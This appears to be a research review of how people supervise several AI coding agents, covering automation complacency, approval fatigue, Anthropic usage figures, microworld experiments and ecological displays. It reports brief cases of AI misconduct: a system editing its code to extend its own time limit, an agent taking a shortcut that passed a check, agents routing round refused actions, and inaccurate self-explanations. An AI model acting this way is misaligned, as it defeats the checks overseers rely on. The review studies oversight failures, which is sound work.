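*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch an automatic system's mistakes. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

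After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability missed far more of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. This is *automation complacency*, usually defined as checking an automated process too little because it has mostly been right. The definition doesn't quite fit this result, since some of the constant routines were consistently poor. Predictable behaviour may be enough to make people check less.

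When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. But a supervisor with several agents always has more than one task. If the result carries over to AI agents, she is most likely to miss a failure by the agent that has behaved the same way for weeks, while another agent is keeping her busy. Experience may not protect her. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

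Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the next stage, when the person knows the automation has failed and has to take over. In their 1995 experiment, people worked on navigation problems with an expert system that left them varying amounts of control, and then the system failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. The effect was smaller when people had kept some of the control. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to passively receiving answers instead of working them out. Their participants had no competing task, so concentrating on a single agent may help a supervisor notice a failure without preparing her to deal with it.

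In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, reports that more automation improved routine work and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and "lumberjack" refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder.

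The meta-analysis expressed each result as a rank correlation, which is 1 if more automation always went with a better result and −1 if it always went with a worse one. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a breakdown and −0.29 for situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the most negative, at −0.84 for both performance after a breakdown and situation awareness. These correlations measure how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found that automation harmed it.

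The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with correlations of 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. These would be the relevant experiments for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, too few to show where the danger begins.

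Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the simulated plant had failed, while the computer aid kept working. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. They conceded that it remains open whether the trade-off holds in complex real work. The first point matters most for AI agents, because a supervisor worries chiefly about the agent's own mistakes, and this experiment didn't test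 how crews cope when the computer aid is wrong.

### Approving one request after another

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, which engineers call management by consent. This gives the supervisor something to do, but it is the same small action over and over. As the requests accumulate, the supervisor pays less attention to them, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

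Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

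The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. A programmer at her own computer might well catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but she would have to catch far more for the requests to be a dependable safeguard.

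Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but this is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because a careful reviewer and an inattentive one can have almost the same approval rate. If five requests in a thousand are dangerous, someone who reads every request and refuses only those five approves 99.5 per cent, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent.

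Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the figures for plans and commands aren't directly comparable as measures of attention. But they show that people who approve commands with little scrutiny still exercise some judgement.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents skipped close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing the risk evidently isn't enough to ensure close review, although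 heavy users may just have more incidents to report and more requests to answer.

The requests themselves are partly responsible for poor review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even a rested, conscientious supervisor would have had trouble judging it. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approving without reading does harm.

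People also approve because they have work to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Refusing an action doesn't always prevent it, because agents often look for another way to do it. A supervisor with three agents has a further reason to approve quickly, since every request she studies keeps one agent waiting and delays her reply to the others.

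### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond causing approval fatigue, using AI agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to oversee them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They blame the design of the agents and the way organisations deploy them, which leave people to approve long streams of actions with little support. The evidence for each step of this argument comes from different sources.

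| Step in the argument | Main evidence | What people were using |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent requests lead people to approve without paying attention | Company documents and developers' own accounts | AI agents |
| Supervisors rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests | A study of experienced developers | AI agents |
| Long use weakens skills and critical thinking | Studies of people writing and working with AI assistance | Mostly chatbots and other AI tools |
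| Passive watchers lose track and struggle to take over | Bainbridge, and Endsley and Kiris | Older automation |
| Careless approvals, used as training data, produce agents that are harder to oversee | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users | Chatbots |

The evidence on AI agents covers how people behave while supervising them. The claim that supervising makes people less *able* to supervise depends on evidence from chatbots and older machines. Fading attention and lost skill also need different remedies. A break may restore a supervisor's attention after fifty requests, but a supervisor who has forgotten how the database works needs practice, as Bainbridge's operators did.

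The last step in the table describes a feedback loop. Tired users approve fluent, confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign that the agent did well, without checking them against anything else, training on them would produce more such summaries, and later users would check even less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals for this reason, but they do not show that the loop has happened with an agent.

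They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it runs. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that experienced users fail to adapt, and the records of how they use agents could support either conclusion.

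### Neglect or selective monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people gradually change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent, Blockchain News reports. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), which makes the change look less like complacency. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed.

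That would be a sensible way to supervise, since a person with three agents can't read everything and may do better to watch for signs of trouble than to glance at every harmless command. The figures are compatible with people supervising this way, but they don't establish it. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so interruptions could rise without her being any more watchful.

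An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether the interruptions were useful. Suppose an agent goes seriously wrong in ten turns out of a hundred. One supervisor stops nine of those ten, while another stops nine turns at random and catches about one of the ten. Both have an interruption rate of 9 per cent.

The experienced users may also have differed from the rest from the start. Anthropic says the figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the study came out would have taken about five a day, weekends included. Anthropic adds that part of the change may come from people switching off a default setting that made them approve every action by hand.

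*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this difficulty by following the same people over time. It tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest tenth, while comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. The proposed changes hadn't become smaller, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

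The study interprets this mainly as habituation, arguing that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would have kept inspecting as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. Several of the agents received updates during the period, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Approval did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. This is only weak evidence against better code as the explanation, because experience and date increase together for any one person. The study acknowledges that it had no direct measure of the code's quality.

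Researchers could get that measure by planting faults themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these planted faults, which they call *canaries*, as a check on overseers. If experienced users monitor selectively, they should catch serious faults at least as often and as early as new users do, while letting more of the trivial ones through. If they have become neglectful, they should also miss serious faults more often, and many of their interruptions should come late or have nothing to do with a fault. Companies could learn part of this from existing records by checking whether the agent had gone wrong before each interruption, and how long before.

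Testing the same people repeatedly would help identify the kind of decline. With fatigue, they should catch fewer faults as a session goes on and recover after a break. With complacency, they should miss more faults from an agent that has been steady for weeks than from an erratic one, even when they are fresh. A loss of skill would show when they make repairs without the agent, and it should grow over months. Researchers would also have to assign automatic approval at random, because people who choose it now may have safer work or better tests.

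## How well the predictions fit people who supervise AI agents

Most of the evidence that people miss side effects and overcorrect comes from volunteers who spent between 15 minutes and a few days running a simulated town, factory or supply chain. A programmer who supervises three coding agents may not make the same errors, because she knows her code, does the job every week and can ask an agent what it is doing. There is now some evidence from people who supervise agents at work, but it covers some of the predictions much better than others.

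### Practice and experience

The average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Participants in the cold-store task spend 13 minutes on it, and most beer-game players play only one game. If they make errors only because they are beginners, people who use agents regularly should soon stop making them.

In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the beer game 20 times each to test how much practice helps. Each person played the distributor, and a program played the other three companies without adding any swings of its own. A game lasted 52 simulated weeks, so each player placed 1,040 orders. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth.

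Half of the players thought aloud during those three attempts. At first they talked mainly about their own stock and the wholesaler's latest orders. By the last attempt they mentioned beer already on its way about three times as often and had begun to plan for changes in demand. They had learned to count pending corrections, which Sterman's players mostly failed to do.

So people can learn to handle a delay. The paper gives two different test statistics for the same comparison, so its significance figures are unreliable, but luck is unlikely to explain a fourfold fall in cost. However, these players had unusually good conditions for learning. Demand rose and fell in the same order in every game, and only the timing shifted, by up to two weeks. Before the first game, players also had to repeat a shorter practice version until they kept its cost below 100. A supervisor of AI agents doesn't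 get 20 attempts at the same day's work, because her tasks differ from day to day and an update can change how her agents behave.

Fu and Gonzalez also tested whether the screen caused some of the errors. The usual screen showed the stocks, orders and costs of every company in the chain. In a second experiment, 20 other people saw only what they needed: demand from the wholesaler and the retailer, their own stock or backlog, and the beer on its way. Their first attempt cost an average of 218, about 40 per cent less than with the full screen. By the eleventh attempt, the two groups' costs were level. Irrelevant numbers explain much of the beginners' trouble but not all of it, because the players with the simpler screen later cut their own costs by more than half.

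Players in Sterman's capital-investment game, who included economists and company presidents, made the errors despite having full information. Evidence from other microworlds on whether expertise helps is mixed. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997. In one, students with a business background managed a simulated property market better than a simulated oil-tanker business. In another, students who had just completed two days of training in simulation and social welfare ran a welfare system no better than students without the training. The review also cites a comparison in which aid professionals with six to eight years' experience dealt with conflicting goals better than postgraduates about to enter the profession.

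Long experience in a field may therefore help where a short course doesn't, though three studies are too few to establish this. Very few people have long experience of supervising several agents. If the habits of writing code by hand don't transfer to that work, even an experienced programmer may be closer to the beginners.

### What a single score can tell

Critics also point out that microworld scores have had little connection with other measures of ability. Hsiao and Richardson found almost no link with cognitive style, and at best a weak one with overall intelligence scores. Either microworlds measure a skill that the usual tests miss, or a score from one game is mostly noise.

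Noise would be enough to hide a real link. Suppose that intelligence and skill at controlling a system truly correlate at 0.5, and that if the same people played twice, their two scores would correlate at only 0.4. Even with a perfect intelligence test, an experimenter who had one score per person would then expect to find a correlation of

0.5 × √0.4 ≈ 0.32

With 40 participants, a correlation of that size is barely statistically significant. The SINUS experiments give a reason to suspect noise, since two groups of eight people who faced the same equations got noticeably different average scores.

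This is a serious objection to using a microworld to choose who should supervise agents. It is a weaker objection to the claim that delays cause errors, because noise in individual scores tends to cancel out when an experimenter compares the averages of large enough groups. Delay also has the most consistent support of any factor that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed. Delay worsened performance in Sterman's capital-investment game, which has strong feedback loops, and in a much simpler task in which the participant tries to influence the mood of a "computer person". They found only one exception, a 1978 experiment.

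A different problem affects experiments that ask people to explain a system. In several of the studies that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed, practice improved people's control of a system but not their answers to questions about it, and in some their answers got worse. When another researcher lengthened the practice to a two-day session, control and knowledge improved together. A supervisor may thus learn to control her agents before she can draw an accurate diagram of what depends on what, and an experiment that relied only on such diagrams would underestimate her ability.

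### Links that make supervision easier

The evidence that coupling makes a system harder to control is weaker than the evidence on delay. In 1980, Mackinnon and Wearing had people run a simulated welfare administration and changed the number of variables, the amount of random variation, and whether the subsystems affected one another. They expected all three to make the task harder. More variables and more randomness did, at least slightly, but people did better when the subsystems interacted. According to Hsiao and Richardson, nobody had replicated this result.

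Hsiao and Richardson suggest that a link can stabilise a system if it pushes a variable back towards its target. In the running example, the company could let the test agent block any database change that breaks a page. This would couple the database and the tests more tightly, but the supervisor would have less to do because the rename would never reach the pages. Funke's side effects, by contrast, moved variables the participant was trying to hold steady.

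The microworld results support the prediction that people supervising AI agents will have trouble when faults spread from one agent's work to another's through links the supervisors don't know about. The broader prediction that more coupling leads to more errors is too simple.

### How agents differ from simulated factories

An AI agent, unlike a beer order, can explain why it renamed a field. It can also ask whether anything else uses the old name, reverse the change on request, or tell the page agent about it. Each of these abilities could prevent an error that microworld players made. A programmer can also usually restore yesterday's code, whereas the team that drilled too many wells in Moro couldn't put the water back. Some actions still can't be undone, such as sending a mailing to customers.

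Such abilities help less if the agent's account is wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They warn that models' explanations of their own steps are often incomplete or inaccurate in ways that are hard to spot, and they regard asking an agent why it acted as a poor substitute for a usable record. They also describe The AI Scientist, a system whose makers set a time limit for each experiment. Unlike the cold store's thermostat, which was confusing but never changed its target temperature, this system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when an experiment ran over, instead of making the experiment faster.

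When agents coordinate among themselves, they save the supervisor some work but give her more to read. Passi and Singh describe how the five agents of Magentic-One worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is just two place names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour.

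Length also reduces the advantage of being able to inspect real code. Funke deliberately hid the equations in his microworld, whereas a programmer can in principle read every line that her agents write. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code and that, according to Anthropic's own team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. People who supervise a system like that can look up any single link between its parts, but they first have to suspect that the link exists.

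### Six agent hours for every human hour

The most detailed figures on supervising agents at work come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and has a commercial interest in how well agents perform. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that explains how the study measured each figure.

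The ratio of six doesn't mean that each employee has six agents to watch, because the count includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for itself. One session with several helpers can log several agent-hours in an hour. The ratio also assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week. If people worked 50, it would fall to 4.8.

How much the agents write is a better guide to how much there is to check. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

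| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent half of a 40-hour week reading would get through less than 5 per cent of the text. She doesn't need to read everything, but if she chose her 5 per cent at random, she would miss a given fault 19 times out of 20. Her chance of finding it depends almost entirely on how well she or a program chooses what to read.

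Employees have responded by spending more of their agent sessions on managing other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that this "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions. It includes planning and reviewing work for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and writing reusable instructions. A program estimated the share by classifying one-line summaries of 2,000 sessions. The estimate counts sessions, not hours, so it does not measure time spent reading results or discussing them in meetings. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the company's April survey included an open question about how AI had changed daily work, and a fifth of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes.

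### Setting the predictions against the evidence

These figures are relevant to only some of the predictions, and earlier experiments are still the best evidence for a few predictions.

| Prediction about a person supervising several AI agents | Status | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Her attention limits how much the agents get done | Supported | Usage records from one company |
| Hidden links between agents reduce the number she can handle | Untested | Experiments with robots |
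| Quality collapses as the agents produce more | Contradicted, for faults that people notice | Reversal rates at two companies |
| She misses more faults outside the work she is changing than inside it | Untested | Individual cases |
| She repeats or strengthens corrections before the first has taken effect | Untested | Microworlds only |
| She checks less carefully after many approvals | Supported, with some doubt about the cause | A planted dangerous command |
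| Months of supervising make her worse at the underlying work | Untested | Older automation and chatbots |

In the table, "supported" means that the evidence fits the general pattern. None of it confirms the specific numbers from the fan-out and delay formulas.

### Overload

Agents at Anthropic spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. This would be expected from fan-out research, since a supervisor can restart only a limited number of processes an hour.

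Waiting is a poor measure of overload, though. A supervisor whose agents run for 12 minutes and then need three minutes of her time can keep only four working on average. If she starts 20, she will be overloaded, working without a pause while each agent is idle 80 per cent of the time. A single agent that works for five minutes and then waits 20 while she is in a meeting is also idle 80 per cent of the time, even though supervising it doesn't overload her.

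The two fields treat waiting differently. Under Cummings and Mitchell's formula, an agent that works for 12 minutes in every hour and waits for the other 48 has a predicted fan-out of 12/48 + 1, or 1.25. By that standard, nobody at Anthropic should run more than one agent. But the formula is based on drones that had to keep to a schedule, and Hochstein notes that Anthropic's study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent costs almost nothing, it may be reasonable to start more agents than a person can attend to.

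The queueing calculation assumes that the supervisor can take requests in any order without much harm. That assumption becomes less reasonable if urgent requests get lost among trivial ones. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box and with a bleeding finger. If one of 20 waiting agents is about to delete customer data and its message looks like the other 19, that agent's place in the queue matters much more than the average wait. The study doesn't report how often urgent requests got lost in this way.

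The figures also don't test the prediction about links between agents. Some of Anthropic's employees presumably ran agents on unrelated tasks, and others ran agents that shared code. To measure the effect of the links, a company would have to compare people who run the same number of agents but with different amounts of shared work, and find the number at which each group's performance falls.

### Whether quality has collapsed

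Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2026 as in December 2025. According to the Korean summary, code written by agents was no more likely than code written by hand to be deleted or reversed later. A pessimistic reader of the microworld literature might have expected the extra output to have many faults.

Wilmers and colleagues made a fairly careful comparison of agent-written and hand-written code that the same person had added to the same directory in the same month. They tracked how much of the code disappeared within 90 days, how much a later bug fix removed, and how often someone explicitly reversed the change. They also looked for signs of haste, such as notes to fix something later or comments that switch off an automatic check.

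*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI, and found something similar. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

If supervisors were letting through obvious faults on a large scale, both companies should have had to reverse more work. The lack of such an increase is the best evidence against a strong prediction of collapse, but there could still be a good deal of hidden damage, because people reverse only the faults they notice. In an invented example, five out of 100 hand-written changes are faulty and people catch four, while eight out of 100 agent-written changes are faulty and people also catch four. The reversal rate is 4 per cent in both cases, but the hand-written changes leave one fault behind and the agent-written ones leave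 four. If the agents also produce five times as many changes, they leave 20 faults behind.

Reversal rates are particularly bad at detecting side effects. When the database agent renamed "phone" to "phone_number", the sensible repair was to change the pages rather than reverse the rename, so the rename would count as a successful change. The fix would delete lines from the pages, and the measure would count those lines as faulty, although they had worked until the rename. If a programmer had written the pages by hand, the agent's mistake would make the programmer's code look worse.

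The comparison at Anthropic also can't show how a heavy load affects a supervisor. If running eight agents made her careless about everything, her hand-written code would get worse too, and the gap between the two kinds of code would stay at zero. She may also keep the hardest parts for herself, which would make the agents' code look better by comparison. A better comparison would follow the same person through weeks with few agents and weeks with many. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters went on to add much more code. They caution that the engineers chose when to adopt, and that more code isn't necessarily better code.

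### Side effects

None of these studies compared how often supervisors catch faults in the work they are changing with how often they catch equally serious faults elsewhere, so the prediction about side effects is untested. But two cases from Passi and Singh's fieldwork illustrate why side effects are hard to see.

In the first, the laboratory asked an agent to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer.

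The second case is closer to the renamed field. The laboratory's analysis passes data between the programming languages Python, which numbers the items in a list from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If an agent doesn't adjust for this when it transfers data, every label shifts by one video frame, even though the code in each language is correct on its own. The program still runs and the graph looks right, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

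Both cases come from a laboratory whose purpose is to find out what agents do wrong. Its researchers examine outputs and records after the agent has finished, when no other agents are waiting for them. A supervisor with two other agents waiting would have less time to ask how an agent arrived at a plausible number. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases can't show how common such faults are in ordinary use.

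Hsiao and Richardson report that when Diehl and Sterman strengthened the feedback in their microworld game, players spent no more time on each decision, although the decisions had become harder. If supervisors behave the same way, they will spend about as long reviewing a change to a shared database as a change of the same length to an isolated page. A company could check this from its existing review times, provided that its records show which parts of the code depend on each other.

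### Overcorrection

No published study has measured overcorrection by people supervising AI agents. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because overcorrection after a delay is one of the best-established errors that people make in microworlds.

InfoQ reports that one proposed change to Claude Code went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewing program spent most of its effort on existing code. The repairs may have introduced new faults, or a strict reviewer may have been slowly working through old ones. Someone could tell which by counting how many of the faults in later rounds came from earlier repairs. Even then, the case involves programs correcting each other, so it wouldn't show how a person corrects them.

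The logs that companies already keep could help test how well the predictions fit human supervisors. They record when a supervisor sends each instruction and when the agent's next result appears. A researcher could count how often supervisors send a second instruction about the same fault before the result of the first appears, and compare teams whose tests take a minute with teams whose tests take an hour. Some repeated instructions would be legitimate, for example if the supervisor had thought of a better solution, so people would have to read a sample of them.

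The size of a correction is harder to measure. "Fix the margin" and "fix the margin properly this time" have no numbers attached. Starting agents does, so Sterman's ordering rule could be adapted to it:

agents started = α × (agents needed − agents working − β × agents still getting ready)

As in the beer game, α is the share of the gap she tries to close at once. A β close to 1 would mean that she counts the agents already on their way, and one close to 0 that she ignores them, as Grizzly's factory player ignored pending beer. The researcher would have to find out how many agents she thought she needed, perhaps by asking her as she worked.

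Such a study might well find very little, because many agents respond within minutes and the delay formula predicts no trouble when the supervisor waits for each result before correcting again. The prediction is more worrying for slow consequences, such as faults that customers report weeks later, and those are also the hardest to trace to one instruction in a log.

### Lapses of attention

The best evidence that supervisors stop paying attention is still Anthropic's test, in which most testers approved a planted dangerous command. Testers refused it less often after many requests. The company's workforce study adds a reason to expect such lapses at work. An engineer whose agents write ten times as much as she could read in a week can't examine everything closely, however motivated she is.

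It doesn't show how many serious faults employees miss as a result. Stable reversal rates might mean employees have learned where to look, or that they and their colleagues overlook the same things. Time in meetings has also risen, by 20 per cent for the median employee and by 16 per cent among technical staff who don't manage anyone. That may be because people now have more decisions to discuss, but the company also tripled in size in a year, which by itself creates more meetings.

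Boston Consulting Group's survey of 1,488 workers can't settle the question either, because it relied on self-reports from a single point in time. If people who oversee more AI tools also report more strain, overseeing the tools might have caused the strain, or people in demanding jobs might have turned to more tools to cope. A tired supervisor also doesn't necessarily miss faults, since she may know that she is tired and check more carefully.

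Passi and Singh's fieldwork suggests that supervisors can notice more if they watch fewer things and choose them well. When an agent classifies a fly's leg movements, the laboratory's lead researcher first looks at a graph of the left and right front legs instead of following every step. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds. But the graph can still look right when every label is one frame out, so he has to know that this fault is possible and check for it separately.

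## Displays that show relations, delays and pending effects

The graph of a fly's front legs is a useful check because it shows how two measurements relate, and either line could look normal by itself even when the relation between them was wrong. A supervisor's screen often has one panel per agent, so she has to remember how the agents' work is connected. An *ecological interface* directly shows the relations and limits that govern a system, as well as the values of its variables. Researchers have tested such displays on simulated plants, and others have redesigned the screens of the microworlds in which people overcorrect.

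### From the purpose of a system to its parts

Control rooms traditionally had one indicator for each sensor. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the drawback by imagining a person who ties a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 meters. The meters show the position of each arm, each lace and the shoe in three dimensions. She has plenty of data but would struggle to notice that a lace had snapped.

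Their alternative begins by analyzing the system at five levels, from its purpose down to its appearance. The level above an item explains why it is there, and the level below explains how it works. The last column of the table applies the levels to the running example.

| Level | In a plant that heats water | In the three-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply enough water at the right temperature | Show customers' details correctly |
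| Governing relations | Water and energy that enter must leave or stay in the tank | Every field that a page reads must exist in the database |
| General functions | Supplying, storing and heating water | Storing, displaying and testing records |
| Parts and settings | Valves, pumps and heaters | Field names, page code and tests |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | Which files and servers hold the code |

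The designer then draws the relations as shapes, so that an operator can see when a relation has changed without doing arithmetic. Where possible, the operator also acts directly on the drawing, for instance by dragging the pointer on a valve.

### Two displays of the same plant

Vicente and Rasmussen's example is DURESS, a simulated plant with two tanks. Two pumped streams feed the tanks through six valves, and each tank has a heater. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet demand. Every control acts after a delay, and heating an empty tank damages it.

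Some systems are designed so that adjusting one variable also changes another. Suppose a tank holds 50 litres at 40 °C and the operator adds 10 litres at 10 °C. The level rises as she intended, but the temperature falls to (50 × 40 + 10 × 10)/60, or 35 °C. Turning up the heater doesn't change the level. Setting the level first therefore takes less work, because an operator who starts with the temperature has to set it again after adjusting the level. In an experiment with a similar system, most people had discovered this after 12 attempts.

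Either stream can feed either tank, so opening a valve for one tank may change the flow to the other. Giving each tank its own stream would prevent this, but then a blockage in one stream would leave a tank without water.

A conventional display of DURESS is a diagram of the parts, with their settings and the level and temperature of each tank. The ecological display keeps the diagram and adds the rates at which water flows and heat enters. It also draws a water balance and an energy balance for each tank. The water balance represents this equation, in which the flows are masses of water per second:

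rate of change of volume = (inflow − outflow) / density

A bar across the top shows the inflow, one across the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. If the top bar is longer, the tank is filling, and the slope of the line shows how fast. If the line is vertical, the level is steady. Between the two balances, a diagonal line maps the tank's energy to its temperature. The diagonal tilts as the volume changes, so the operator can see why adding water has changed the temperature.

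When a valve is set to open but is blocked, the parts diagram shows only an open valve. The ecological display also shows that no water is passing through it. If a temperature drifts unexpectedly, the operator looks at the diagonal. If it has tilted, the cause lies in the water balance. If it hasn't, she checks the energy balance to see whether the heat coming in or going out has changed.

The same funnel could show the supervisor her review backlog. In the fourth hour of the earlier example, when her agents' output starts to fall, the top of the funnel would still be wider than the bottom.

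### Experiments with operators

In 1990 these advantages were predictions, and Vicente and Rasmussen wrote that only an experiment could confirm them. In the thesis *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente found no earlier experiment that compared a display built on these levels with any other kind.

The main evidence on faults comes from a six-month study by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, described in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*. One group ran a later version of the plant, DURESS II, with an ecological display, and another used a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Overall, people with the ecological display detected faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster.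 Individuals also differed substantially, so a better display may matter less than who is using it. Still, the study lasted long enough for the novelty of the display to wear off, unlike most microworld experiments.

*Designing for Adaptation* lists several studies that introduced faults into a running simulation, including work by Pawlak and Vicente (1996) and by Christoffersen's team. This method brings the results closer to real operations but makes them harder to explain. Two operators may face the same leak with different amounts of water in the tank because of what each did beforehand. In the 1990 designs, the ecological display also contained information that the parts diagram lacked, such as flow rates. An experiment that compares two such displays can't show whether the drawing itself helps or a plain list of the extra numbers would work as well.

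Vicente (1996) argued in *Improving Dynamic Decision-Making in Complex-Systems Through Ecological Interface Design* that researchers who study microworlds had paid little attention to displays, and that better displays can significantly improve people's decisions in complex systems. He was reviewing his own laboratory's programme, so results from other settings are a useful check. In *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, experienced army officers used either an ecological display or a version of an existing one, and the ecological display had a significant advantage on six of seven measures.

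Ecological displays may help most when something unexpected happens. When licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator had to watch for unanticipated events, they did markedly better with ecological displays than with displays that copied the plant's layout. On other kinds of tasks, they did about equally well with both. An unannounced change to a shared database is more like the unanticipated events, so the lack of a difference on other tasks is less discouraging for supervisors of AI agents.

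### New screens for old microworlds

Better screens have reduced the errors people make when controlling microworlds, but they have not come close to removing most of them. Poor screens are therefore probably not the main reason people control microworlds badly.

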